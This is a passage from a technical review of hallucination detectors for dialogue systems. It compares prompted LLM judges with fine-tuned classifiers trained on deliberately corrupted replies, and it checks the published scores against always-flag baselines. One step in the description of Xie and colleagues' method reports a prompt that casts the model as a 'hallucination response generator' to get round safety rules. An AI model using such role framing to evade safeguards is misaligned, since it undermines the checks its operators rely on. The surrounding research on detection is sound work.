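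| FOCUS | 34 | 60 | 43 | 37 | 49 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37 | 97 | 53 | – | – | – |
| Always flag | 36 | 100 | 53 | 38 | 100 | 55 |

No detector from 2024 matches the always-flag baseline on either kind of dialogue. Chen and colleagues compared their detectors with random guessing, a much lower baseline with an F1 of 38 on task-oriented dialogues and 44 on chit-chat.

GPT-4 could tell some bad dialogues from good ones. The percentages imply that it flagged 31 of the 210 task-oriented dialogues and that 23 of those flags were correct, while random flagging would have got about 11 right. Its overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 64% for flagging nothing and 36% for flagging everything. But it missed more than two thirds of the bad dialogues, which F1 penalises heavily. An F1 around 50 on this test is no evidence of a good detector, because a program can get that score without reading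 the dialogue.

The evidence for FOCUS is weaker. Its flags were right 34% of the time on task-oriented dialogues and 37% on chit-chat, both slightly below the base rate, so random flags would have done as well. This is probably because FOCUS looks for names the model generated with low confidence, while the typical errors in these dialogues are incoherent or irrelevant replies. A reply can contradict something the customer said earlier without containing any unlikely words.

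Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4's F1 on task-oriented dialogues from 43 to 52. It found seven more of the 75 bad dialogues and raised three more false alarms. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning, worked examples and retrieval all help, but reasoning lowered GPT-4's F1 on general-knowledge dialogues from 46 to 34, and one worked example made almost no difference on task-oriented dialogues. Google search results raised its F1 on general knowledge from 46 to 55. The researchers did not try them on task-oriented dialogue or chit-chat because they saw no specific knowledge to look up there.

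A model can also correctly flag a reply as hallucinated but misidentify the error. When Chen and colleagues also required the correct type of hallucination, GPT-4's F1 across all four kinds of dialogue fell to 32. Its F1 was 56 for reasoning errors but only 6 for irrelevance and 5 for overreliance.

### Too few flags or too many

GPT-3.5 flagged only 33 of the 1,103 dialogues, even though its prompt put the chance of an error at 40% or more. Chen and colleagues call this overconfidence, since GPT-3.5 had written most of the dialogues. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-30B and Vicuna-33B had written none of the dialogues and found only 5% and 4% of the hallucinated task-oriented ones.

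Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in the opposite way, flagging all but 12 of the 210 task-oriented dialogues. It caught 73 of the 75 hallucinated ones but also flagged 125 of the 135 good ones, so its accuracy was only 40%. Its F1 was ten points higher than GPT-4's but less than one point above the baseline of flagging every dialogue.

The difference matters more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 dialogues, 4% of them hallucinated, and both detectors make mistakes at the same rates as on DiaHalu. GPT-4 would find about 12 of the 40 bad dialogues and raise 57 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash would find 39 and raise about 890, so using it to choose dialogues for human review would save the company almost no work.

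A model's age alone does not explain whether it flags too little or too much. GPT-4 Turbo flagged too little when Chen and colleagues used it as a detector, but too much on RAGTruth, where the prompt was different and the model had to compare an answer, a summary or a description with its source. Vukovic and colleagues report that it found 96% of the hallucinations in RAGTruth, at a precision of 43%.

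Results also depend on which model judges the reply. Vukovic and colleagues gave four models the same prompt on RAGTruth. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 had about 95% recall and about 50% precision. Llama 3.3 70B flagged fewer responses, with 55% recall and 78% precision, and GPT-OSS 20B had 69% for both. The first three models have similar F1 scores, between 62 and 65, despite the large differences in their recall and precision.

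Low recall also remains a problem. In the study of mental-health chatbots, GPT judges found only 9% of hallucinations in the researchers' own data and under 2% in a public dataset. On the related task of finding important omissions in replies, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught all of them, but only 19% of its flags were right. A company cannot tell in advance whether its judge will miss hallucinations or raise false alarms, so it has to label some of its own conversations and measure both precision and recall, then do so again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

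Gemini 2.5 Flash is itself an old model by now, and current ones may do better on DiaHalu.

### A judge in a food-ordering system

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the language-model judge built into their company's commercial food-ordering agent, using a Singapore coffee brand as the test case. A program generated conversations with five to nine customer turns, including many difficult situations, and a reviewer read the full transcripts. In the first batch, the reviewer found nine recurring problems, of which the system's automatic quality gate had caught two. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the reviewer confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none.

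These figures are weak evidence about the judge, because its verdict never affected the gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. The judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. It wrote such notes on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and 113 of those were recorded as failures of brand voice because no category fitted better.

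Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that the judge usually detects the problem but the system discards its notes. However, they did not check whether the notes were right. When two people independently labelled 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The judge wrote notes on 57%. If the two sets of conversations are comparable, many of the notes must be false alarms, and connecting the judge to the gate would block many good conversations.

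The judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads. In one test conversation, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. The correct order depends on an offer the agent made three turns earlier, so a judge that scores only the latest reply cannot check whether the agent confirmed the right one. The researchers propose showing the judge the contents of the cart before and after each turn and adding categories for errors of this kind, but they have not yet tested either change.

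## Training a classifier on deliberately corrupted replies

A few hundred labelled conversations are enough to evaluate a prompted detector. With several thousand labelled replies, a company can fine-tune its own detector, which usually means adjusting the weights of a small language model on examples of good and hallucinated replies. This detector is fast and cheap to run, but training it takes more hallucinations than most companies have on record, so researchers make synthetic ones by putting errors into good replies.

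### Why labelled errors are scarce

If 4% of a system's replies are hallucinated, people have to label about 25,000 replies to find 1,000 hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues paid an average of $0.20 per labelled reply, so this would cost $5,000. GPT-4 wrote their synthetic replies for $0.008 each, or $8 per thousand. Natural errors can be even rarer. Annotators for *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of reviews of research papers, found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 reviews.

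The labels are also unreliable and go out of date. Das and colleagues had to reject 21% of the crowd workers' answers when collecting labels for GPT-2's replies. Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to act as a detector, and its F1 was 0.78 on a collection of errors from 2020 but 0.13 on one from late 2023 that included GPT-4's output. The collections also differ in other ways, but a detector trained on an old system's mistakes may well miss those of a newer one.

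A deliberately corrupted reply needs no separate labeling, because whoever changed it knows which words are wrong. The original serves as the good example. These labels are sometimes wrong, because the original may already contain a mistake or the change may not make the reply false.

### From a reply to a probability

Das and colleagues built a typical detector on an encoder, a network that turns each word of a text into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. They tried BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three encoders with 110 to 125 million weights that had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. Their best version works like this:

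1. The input is the last four turns of the dialogue history, the relevant facts from the knowledge graph, and the reply, with a code that marks where the reply starts.
2. The encoder outputs a list of numbers for each word.
3. The detector merges these lists into one by keeping the largest number in each position.
4. A small added network turns the merged list into p, the probability that the reply is hallucinated.

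A word-level detector leaves out the merging and classifies each word separately, so it can mark the wrong name in a reply.

Training compares p with the correct label y, which is 1 for a hallucinated reply and 0 for a good one. The usual measure of the mismatch over N examples is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

For a hallucinated reply, only the first term contributes to the loss. A p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a p of 0.1 gives 2.30, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce L. For a word-level detector, the sum runs over words instead of replies.

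The detector flags a reply when p reaches a threshold. The default is 0.5, but developers can tune it on labelled data. *HALT-RAG* (2025), for instance, uses 0.395 for question answering.

The detector's probabilities are often too extreme. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, corrected them by dividing the raw scores by 1.69 before converting them to probabilities. This lowers a p of 0.95 to 0.85 but leaves every reply on the same side of 0.5. However, half the replies in their training data were hallucinated. If the true base rate is 4% and the errors look like those in the training data, a p of 0.85 corresponds to a real probability of only about 19%. A company therefore has to use its own conversations to set the threshold, even if all the training data is synthetic.

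### Swapping the names

An example from Das and colleagues shows what each way of corrupting a reply produces. A user asks who directed *The Dark Knight* and what else the director has made that is unrelated to Batman. The good reply is "Christopher Nolan was the director. He also directed Insomnia and Inception." The only facts supplied with it are that Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* and that he is a film director.

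*Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) describes a word-level detector for finding wrong names, which a second module then replaces with names from the knowledge graph. The researchers had no labelled errors to train the detector on, so they corrupted the human replies in OpenDialKG in two ways.

For 60% of the corrupted examples, they replaced each name with another of the same type that appeared neither in the dialogue history nor in the nearby part of the graph. The reply about Nolan might become "Ridley Scott was the director. He also directed Titanic and Jaws." For the other 40%, they swapped the subject and object of a fact, which could produce "Inception was the director. He also directed Insomnia and Christopher Nolan." A detector needs the facts, or a good knowledge of cinema, to reject the first version, but it can reject the second because a film can't be a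 director.

Dziri and colleagues tested the detector, a large version of RoBERTa, on 500 GPT-2 replies in which people had marked the hallucinated words. Training on exchanged names alone gave an F1 of 38%, and training on replaced names alone gave 56%. Training on both gave 70%, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 61%.

The researchers conclude that the detector can find both kinds of error, but the test provides little evidence that it can find misused facts. In an earlier sample of replies that GPT-2 generated the same way, about 18% had unsupported material as their only error, while under 4% misused a fact from the graph. The 70% therefore mostly reflects success with invented entities.

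The human replies used as good examples were also doubtful. Dziri and colleagues found that 55% of the human replies in OpenDialKG mention names that neither the dialogue history nor the directly linked facts support, yet the finished detector flagged only 5% of the human replies in the test set. It was trained on thousands of human replies labelled as good, so it had probably learned to accept unsupported names that looked like the ones people use.

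Das and colleagues modelled their corruptions on the errors they had observed in GPT-2's replies, and called the resulting data FADE. To replace a name such as Nolan, they searched an index that held a short document of facts about each name. A close match gives "Steven Spielberg was the director", a poor match gives "Joe Biden was the director", and a match from a related category gives "Warner Bros was the director". They rejected candidates that appeared in the conversation history or had a direct link to the original name.

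For errors that misuse real facts, they took the replacement from the facts linked to the original name, ranking each fact by a weighted score:

score = β × similarity + (1 − β) × BM25

Similarity measures how close two facts are in meaning, BM25 is a standard search formula based on shared words, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. The highest-ranked fact might produce "The Dark Knight was the director", and the lowest-ranked "United States of America was the director". A final procedure also corrupts earlier turns, for example by calling *Spider-Man* the sequel to *The Dark Knight Rises*, to imitate a conversation that already contains errors.

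The researchers then made four mixtures of corrupted and good replies, and trained and tested a detector on each. In the table, the always-flag baseline is calculated from the share of hallucinated replies, and the false alarms are calculated from the published recall and related scores.

| Mixture | Hallucinated | F1 | Always flag | Good replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as GPT-2's errors | 28% | 78 | 43 | 15% |
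| Balanced | 50% | 88 | 67 | 20% |
| Extra misused facts | 59% | 90 | 75 | 24% |
| Extra invented entities | 63% | 91 | 77 | 27% |

The detector with the highest F1 also raises the most false alarms. Its score is high largely because most of the replies in its test set are hallucinated. On a booking system that makes few errors, staff would waste much less time checking false alarms if they used the detector with the lowest F1.

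F1 also varied by type of error and was lowest for the most common error in GPT-2's real replies, a name that resembles the right one, such as Spielberg for Nolan. It was 75 for these names and between 87 and 91 for every other type.

On 500 replies that people had checked, the FADE detectors scored between 90 and 94, against 84 for one trained on the corruptions from *Neural Path Hunter*. But 300 of those replies were FADE's own corruptions. The detectors did worse on two outside collections, BEGIN and FaithDial, where the source is a passage of text. Their best F1 scores were 55 on BEGIN and 71 on FaithDial, while a model trained on general inference data reached 61 and 82. Das and colleagues point out that the errors in those collections are of a very different kind. This is a fair explanation for the lower scores, but a company can't choose which kinds of errors its dialogue system will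 make.

### Having a language model write the errors

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to corrupt replies for *HaluEval*. They gave it the facts, the dialogue history and the correct reply, and told it to write a plausible but false one. The prompt described three patterns based on those of Das and colleagues, in which a name is replaced with a similar name, a dissimilar name, or a dissimilar name of another type. ChatGPT wrote two false replies for each conversation, one after receiving all the instructions at once and one after receiving them step by step.

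A filtering stage then picked whichever of two false replies was harder to detect. Each example in the filtering prompt pairs a right reply with a false one, and the correct choice is the right reply. ChatGPT had to choose between two false replies, so it should have picked the one that looked more like a correct answer.

HaluEval's prompt also uses the Nolan reply as its worked example, with the same false version, "Steven Spielberg was the director." ChatGPT seems to have followed that example closely, since 8,330 of the 10,000 false dialogue replies use the similar-name pattern.

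HaluEval tested prompted detectors, and Li and colleagues did not train a detector themselves. In 2023, ChatGPT classified 72% of the dialogue replies correctly, Claude 2 classified 65% correctly, and GPT-3 scored 50%, which is chance level. Giving ChatGPT the relevant facts raised its accuracy only to 74%.

In 2026, Chundru and Biswas trained DeBERTa-v3, a newer encoder, on HaluEval's three tasks. On dialogue it reached 83% accuracy and an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.97 on question answering and 0.96 on summaries. They suggest that dialogue is harder because replies are short and leave much unsaid.

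Chundru and Biswas also measured how F1 changes with the amount of training data. Across the three tasks, 2,100 examples gave an F1 of 0.01, 5,300 gave 0.70 and 10,500 gave 0.82. They conclude that about 5,000 examples are enough for a usable detector. However, half the replies are hallucinated, so flagging every reply would score 0.67, almost as high as training on 5,300 examples. A company should probably plan for at least 10,000 examples.

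Zhang and colleagues objected that this approach requires the developer to decide in advance what errors look like, and that it corrupts replies written by people although the detector will have to check replies written by a machine. They had GPT-4 rewrite 2,000 of its own chatbot replies on OpenDialKG twice, once to make them false and once to make them faithful. For the false version, they prompted GPT-4 to change a detail so that the reply conflicted with the history and facts, without naming any types of error. They also asked it to make the error hard for a person to spot and to keep the length about the same.

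A false rewrite of the reply about Nolan might end "Insomnia and Inception, which he calls his favourites". The faithful rewrite would probably be just "Christopher Nolan was the director", because the prompt required the history or the facts to support every word, and neither mentions the other two films. By this standard, the original reply, which the earlier methods used as a good example, also counts as a hallucination.

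GPT-4's false rewrites resembled the chatbot's natural errors more than earlier synthetic errors did. GPT-4 added an attribute to a real entity in 53% of the rewrites, close to the 54% among natural errors. The share was 44% in HaluEval and 16% in FADE, where two thirds of the errors were new entities. But 31% of the natural errors fitted none of the named types, compared with 5% of the rewrites, so GPT-4 did not reproduce the full range of its own mistakes.

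To compare the training sets, Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model, T5-base, on each one and tested it on 312 of GPT-4's unaltered replies, 132 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. They also tested three detectors that needed no such training: SelfCheckGPT; G-Eval, which has GPT-4 score the reply; and SCALE, which compares the reply with chunks of the source. They scored each detector by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated replies and the F1 for good ones. A detector that flagged every reply as hallucinated would score 0.297.

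| Detector | Macro-F1 | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, inference model | 0.579 | 0.93 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.608 | 2.79 |
| SCALE | 0.687 | 0.22 |
| T5 trained on FADE | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| T5 trained on HaluEval | 0.702 | 0.20 |
| T5 trained on GPT-4's rewrites | 0.762 | 0.20 |

These scores date from 2024, and a current model might well beat G-Eval's score. The comparison between the three training sets is less likely to become outdated, because only the data changed. The test was fairly easy because, of the 402 replies that annotators rated, the researchers included only those with clear ratings.

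Rewriting also left hallucinations in about half of the "good" training examples. In a sample of 100 conversations, 41% of the chatbot's original replies were faithful, compared with 51% of the faithful rewrites. Even so, macro-F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.683 when the researchers used the original replies as the good examples instead.

The detector did not transfer well to BEGIN. When Zhang and colleagues applied it without further training, its macro-F1 was 0.518, compared with 0.455 for random guessing and 0.543 for a prompted GPT-4.

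Later projects have made the data larger or the errors harder to detect. *HalluDial* (2024) provides 146,856 dialogue samples and uses them to train a model that detects, locates and explains errors. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), the generator improves along with the detector, so its false claims become harder to catch. That work checks claims against documents rather than dialogue, but the idea should suit a booking system, where the developer wants to train the detector on errors it currently misses.

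### Errors borrowed from other bookings

The datasets so far consist mostly of conversations about films, books and music. In *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, Pan, Cadamuro and Groh instead used booking tasks from MultiWOZ 2.1, which covers restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions, and M2M, which covers films and restaurants. They checked every stage of the pipeline as well as the final reply.

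They first had ChatGPT act as each module on 500 samples from MultiWOZ, and three people labelled each output. ChatGPT hallucinated in 6.0% of cases when identifying the domain, 17.0% when tracking the user's requirements, 28.8% when choosing the next action, and 17.6% when writing the reply. In one case, it classified a customer's request for a taxi to a museum as a request about attractions.

To train a detector, Pan and colleagues did not write any false outputs. They took correct outputs from other conversations and ranked them by a hallucination score:

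S_h = S_r − S_s

S_r measures how closely the candidate relates to the current conversation, and S_s measures how similar it is to the correct reply. The candidate with the highest score is on topic but different from the correct reply. For instance, when a customer asks for a cheap guesthouse and the correct reply is "What area of town?", the method picks "I don't have anything in that area. Can I look somewhere else?" In the conversation about Nolan, it would also borrow a whole reply, perhaps one about the director of another superhero film.

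The detector is DistilBERT, a small encoder, with a few extra trainable weights for each module and domain. On MultiWOZ outputs, half of which were synthetic errors, its accuracy ranged from 82% for actions to 94% for requirements. GPT-4, without training for this task, ranged from 81% to 89%. DistilBERT was more accurate on all four modules, but on M2M's replies GPT-4 was more accurate, with 87% against 78%.

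Pan and colleagues then tested both on ChatGPT's 500 real outputs. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column, calculated from the hallucination rates, is the accuracy of a program that never flags anything.

| Module | Fine-tuned DistilBERT | GPT-4 | Never flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 95.9 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Requirements | 82.7 | 81.9 | 83.0 |
| Next action | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 |
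| Reply | 81.4 | 77.1 | 82.4 |

The researchers take these results as evidence that their synthetic errors simulate real ones. The last column undermines that conclusion, because on three of the four modules the trained detector was slightly less accurate than doing nothing. It may still have caught some real errors at the price of some false alarms, but accuracy alone can't show that, and they do not report precision or recall. (Tests on natural errors have a section of their own below.)

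### Learning the style instead of the error

A fine-tuned detector can also score well through shortcut learning, which *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes as a model's use of a superficial pattern that happens to predict the right answer. In HaluEval's dialogue data, people wrote the good replies and ChatGPT wrote the false ones. If ChatGPT's sentences are longer or its punctuation tidier, a classifier can reduce its loss by learning to recognise ChatGPT's style rather than factual errors.

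A test set made the same way won't expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too. The shortcut fails in deployment, where a language model writes both the good and the bad replies.

A classifier may use length as a shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated replies tend to be longer, both in HaluEval and in its own main datasets, and that simple length statistics often match more elaborate detectors. Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to add no more than about five words when it wrote false answers and summaries, but their prompt for dialogue has no such limit.

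Wording can also distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that a simple comparison of word use reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval's question-answering part. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing. However, the comparison uses the text of the correct answer, which a detector in a booking system would not have. The result therefore casts doubt on HaluEval as a test more than it shows that a classifier reading one reply at a time could do as well.

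Chundru and Biswas tested this more directly by removing the supporting facts from the test inputs, leaving only the conversation and the reply. F1 on summaries fell from 0.96 to 0.73, which suggests that the detector had been comparing the summaries with their sources. On dialogue it fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. They conclude from the overall drop that the detector reasons about the evidence, but it seems to need hardly any evidence for dialogue. It might be using facts from its original training, such as that Spielberg did not direct *The Dark Knight*, or it might be recognising ChatGPT's style. Testing the detector on the reply alone would help to separate these explanations.

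The detector would do poorly on a restaurant's opening hours, which it can't learn in advance. It also failed on scientific claims. It flagged nearly all of them, and its F1 of 0.52 is the same as it would get by flagging every claim.

Swapping names avoids the difference in style because the rest of the sentence stays as a person wrote it, but it leaves other clues that the reply was corrupted. "Warner Bros was the director" sounds wrong even to a reader who has never heard of the film, which may be why FADE's detectors caught such errors much more easily than a switch from Nolan to Spielberg.

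A more general remedy is to have the same kind of author write both the good and the false replies. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite both. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), which trains a detector on general text, uses Qwen3-32B both to write the responses and to insert the errors. Pan and colleagues go furthest, since each of their false replies is a correct reply borrowed from elsewhere in the same collection. Xie and colleagues instead try to match the style of the synthetic errors to that of the good replies, as the next section explains.

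Developers can check whether a detector relies on patterns specific to one generator by testing it on errors from another. The detectors in *HalluPeer* learned only from errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted. When the researchers tested them on errors from Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the average F1 for the first of three tasks changed by only 0.01 to 0.02. So the detectors had not merely learned patterns specific to Qwen, although they could still have learned patterns that all three models share.

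A company with a system already in use can avoid synthetic errors. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), a first detector sorts real replies, and people check the ones it flags. Confirmed hallucinations become training examples of bad replies, and false alarms become examples of good replies that are easy to mistake for bad ones. Large general models check the replies that the detector passes, and the developers discard any that these models judge to be hallucinated. They then retrain the detector and repeat the process. This keeps the cost of labelling down because people read only the replies the detector flags. But a hallucination that both the detector and the general models miss goes into the training data as a good reply.

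## Prompted and fine-tuned detectors compared on recommendation and sales dialogues

Xie and colleagues at Amazon tested prompted and fine-tuned detectors on errors that language models had added to dialogues from OpenDialKG, ReDial and SalesBot. The fine-tuned detectors had a mean F1 of 0.938 and the prompted ones 0.613. Fine-tuning helped, but these averages exaggerate the benefit. The fine-tuned detectors may also have scored well partly by recognising machine-written text rather than errors.

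The researchers had in mind a company that has examples of good replies but no record of its dialogue system's mistakes, because the system has not launched yet.

### Writing errors to a pattern and a style

The method needs a generator to write false replies and a judge to choose between them. In the experiments, the same language model did both jobs. For each good reply, the process has four steps:

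1. The generator receives the dialogue history, the good reply, one error pattern with an example, and a style guide. Its prompt also tells it to act as a "hallucination response generator", to get round safety rules that might stop it from writing false replies.
2. It writes three false replies that fit the pattern.
3. The judge scores each from 1 to 10, giving higher scores to replies that are more hallucinated and more plausible. The one with the highest score goes into the dataset.
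4. The generator and judge do the same for the other two patterns.

Suppose a user asks for a comedy and a good reply is "You should try *Airplane!*, it always makes me laugh." The entity pattern might produce "You should try *Schindler's List*, it always makes me laugh." The irrelevant pattern might produce "Popcorn is made from maize," and the nonsensical pattern "Yes, a film is a film."

The style guide is meant to stop a detector from using length or tone as a shortcut. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote it by reading the good replies in batches and listing the features of each batch. It then merged these lists, also in batches, until a short list remained. The final list had six features for OpenDialKG, eight for ReDial and seven for SalesBot. For example, ReDial's guide includes personal opinions and the occasional joke, and SalesBot's includes closing questions such as "Do you need more help?"

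Some of these features concern content more than style. OpenDialKG's guide requires relevant replies, which conflicts with the irrelevant pattern, so the prompt gives the pattern priority. The guide also requires the generator to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, but the example nonsensical reply about "Yeah 3x" doesn't do this.

The guide had a modest effect. Xie and colleagues measured how far the false replies were from the good ones in meaning and word frequency. With the guide, the average distance fell by 12% on OpenDialKG, 11.5% on ReDial and 7% on SalesBot. Some distance has to remain, because a false reply should differ from a good one in content.

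The error patterns mattered more than the style guide. When tested on errors generated by the full method, detectors lost about 0.01 F1 if their training data was made without the style guide and 0.07 to 0.09 if it was made without the error patterns. The larger drop is partly because the test errors followed those patterns.

The last part of the method mixes data from several generators so that a detector doesn't depend on patterns specific to one. Keeping the amount of data the same, the researchers tried five mixtures: one for each of three model families, one of the larger models and one of the smaller models.

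### Scores by collection and error type

For each collection, six models each generated 3,000 false replies to go with the same 1,000 good ones. The models were Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 2, Mixtral 8×7B and Mistral Large. The fine-tuned detectors were RoBERTa classifiers trained on 70% of a dataset and tested on another 20%. The prompted detectors were the same six models that generated the false replies, each judging its own errors.

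The table gives mean F1 scores. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Collection | Detector | Entity errors | Nonsensical | Irrelevant | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDialKG | Prompted | 0.670 | 0.587 | 0.551 | 0.638 |
| | Fine-tuned, one generator | 0.858 | 0.932 | 0.947 | 0.920 |
| | Fine-tuned, mixed data | 0.829 | 0.931 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| ReDial | Prompted | 0.615 | 0.581 | 0.532 | 0.606 |
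| | Fine-tuned, one generator | 0.849 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.932 |
| | Fine-tuned, mixed data | 0.793 | 0.957 | 0.966 | 0.913 |
| SalesBot | Prompted | 0.616 | 0.559 | 0.505 | 0.595 |
| | Fine-tuned, one generator | 0.932 | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.963 |
| | Fine-tuned, mixed data | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.984 | 0.950 |

Irrelevant replies were the easiest for the fine-tuned detectors and the hardest for the prompted ones. This may reflect a difference in definition more than in ability. Xie and colleagues describe asking the prompted models directly whether a reply was hallucinated. A model could reasonably answer no to the true but irrelevant remark about popcorn. The fine-tuned detectors had learned from about 700 examples per dataset that such remarks count as hallucinations. A prompt that states this definition might therefore close part of the gap with little extra work.

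### How large the gap is

If the test sets keep the datasets' three-to-one mix, the always-flag baseline has an F1 of 0.857. A coin flip has an F1 of 0.60, from a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5. The average prompted detector scored 0.613, about the same as a coin flip, and Xie and colleagues call it "only slightly above chance". The average fine-tuned detector scored 0.08 above the always-flag baseline.

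These baselines also assume that F1 is calculated with hallucinated replies as the positive class. The prompted detectors' scores are consistent with both assumptions. On OpenDialKG, their F1 was 0.638 for all errors together but averaged 0.603 over the three types separately. F1 rises in this way when the number of hallucinated replies triples and the number of good ones stays the same.

The models also differed widely as prompted detectors, which the average doesn't show. The next table compares each model's performance as a prompted detector with that of a RoBERTa detector trained on that model's errors and tested on the same kind of data.

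| Model that wrote the errors | Prompted: OpenDialKG | ReDial | SalesBot | Fine-tuned: OpenDialKG | ReDial | SalesBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.401 | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.995 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.562 | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.448 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.972 |
| Mistral Large | 0.837 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.891 | 0.930 | 0.951 |
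| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.792 | 0.816 | 0.737 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.973 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.684 | 0.895 | 0.834 | 0.923 |
| Always flag | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8×7B lower the prompted average, and a company that tried them as detectors would soon replace them. Mistral Large was the best prompted model on all three collections, with a mean of 0.835. The fine-tuned detectors averaged 0.924 on errors by the same model. Their lead is 0.09 over Mistral Large, compared with 0.325 over the prompted average.

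Even Mistral Large scored below the always-flag baseline, but it was far more useful than this score suggests. On OpenDialKG, its F1 was 0.837 overall and 0.854, 0.831 and 0.807 on the three error types. If the test for each type used the same good replies, these four scores imply that the model caught about 72% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 2% of the good replies. The scores on the other two collections imply a similar recall and a false-alarm rate of at most about 5%. If 40 of 1,000 replies were hallucinated, a detector with the OpenDialKG rates would catch 29 of them and raise about 20 false alarms, while flagging every reply would raise 960 false alarms.

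The headline score for fine-tuned detectors is similarly hard to interpret. With three hallucinated replies for each good one, an F1 of 0.938 could come from a detector that flags none of the good replies or from one that flags 40% of them. In a booking system, where nearly all replies are good, most of the second detector's flags would be false alarms.

### Recognising the author instead of the error

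The six language models wrote all the false replies, while people wrote the good ones, except in much of SalesBot, where BlenderBot did. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the six models' style. Most of the measured distance between good and false replies remained even with the style guide.

Language models can often spot machine-written conversation without being trained to do so. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly picked which of two dialogues was between two humans 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Single replies offer fewer clues than whole dialogues, but each RoBERTa detector was trained on 2,800 labelled examples.

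In a side experiment that gives a stronger reason for concern, Xie and colleagues repeated the study with the five error patterns proposed by a language model. Detectors trained on OpenDialKG scored between 0.987 and 1.000 on errors from the same generator. The patterns include errors as different as false information and an inconsistent persona, so the near-perfect scores suggest that the detectors had found something all the false replies shared.

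The same detectors failed on the other collections. On ReDial they averaged 0.669 on each of the five error types, and on SalesBot exactly 0.667, which is what a detector would score by flagging every reply when half are hallucinated. The detectors had apparently learned what a good OpenDialKG reply looks like and treated anything else as hallucinated. The researchers instead interpret the experiment as confirming that their method works regardless of where the patterns come from.

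The evidence from the three hand-written patterns is more mixed. In another test, the researchers left one pattern out of the training data and measured how well the detectors caught it. Leaving out entity errors on OpenDialKG cut F1 on those errors from 0.858 to 0.451. A detector that relied only on signs of machine writing should still have caught them, because the same model wrote all three kinds of error. But an entity error can keep nearly all the wording of the good reply, as the one about *Schindler's List* does, so it may carry few such signs.

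Leaving out either of the other patterns made almost no difference on OpenDialKG. F1 stayed at 0.932 for nonsensical replies and fell from 0.947 to 0.931 for irrelevant ones. The two kinds of reply are similar, so training on one may be enough to catch the other. But the generator also writes both from scratch, so the detector could be recognising the generator's style.

One could check this directly by having the generator write good replies too, as GPT-4 did for Zhang and colleagues, and counting how many of them the detector flags.

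### Errors the detector has not seen

The fall to 0.451 is itself a problem. If the detectors flagged hardly any good replies, that score means they caught less than a third of the entity errors. Xie and colleagues describe the loss on unseen patterns as small, which is fair for the other two patterns but not for this one. This table of F1 scores on entity errors shows that mixing data from several generators helped considerably.

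| Collection | One generator, pattern in training | One generator, pattern left out | Mixed data, pattern in training | Mixed data, pattern left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDialKG | 0.858 | 0.451 | 0.829 | 0.762 |
| ReDial | 0.849 | 0.719 | 0.793 | 0.773 |
| SalesBot | 0.932 | 0.751 | 0.904 | 0.822 |

Mixing made detectors slightly worse on entity errors they had trained on. It also lowered F1 on the other two patterns when those were new to the detector, for instance from 0.932 to 0.865 on OpenDialKG's nonsensical replies. Mixing is probably still worthwhile for a booking system, since a wrong name does more harm than a remark the customer can see is odd.

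The losses on entity errors also varied by generator. F1 on unseen entity errors in OpenDialKG was 0.181 with training data from Claude 3 Haiku and 0.709 with training data from Mistral Large. A company that builds its training data with one model takes a risk that it can measure only by testing on errors outside the patterns in that data.

### Errors from another generator

The model behind a dialogue system will often differ from the one that generated the detector's training data. When Xie and colleagues tested each detector on errors from the five generators it had not been trained on, mean F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.846, just below the baseline of flagging every response. Detectors trained on data from a mix of generators reached 0.878 on errors from generators outside that mix.

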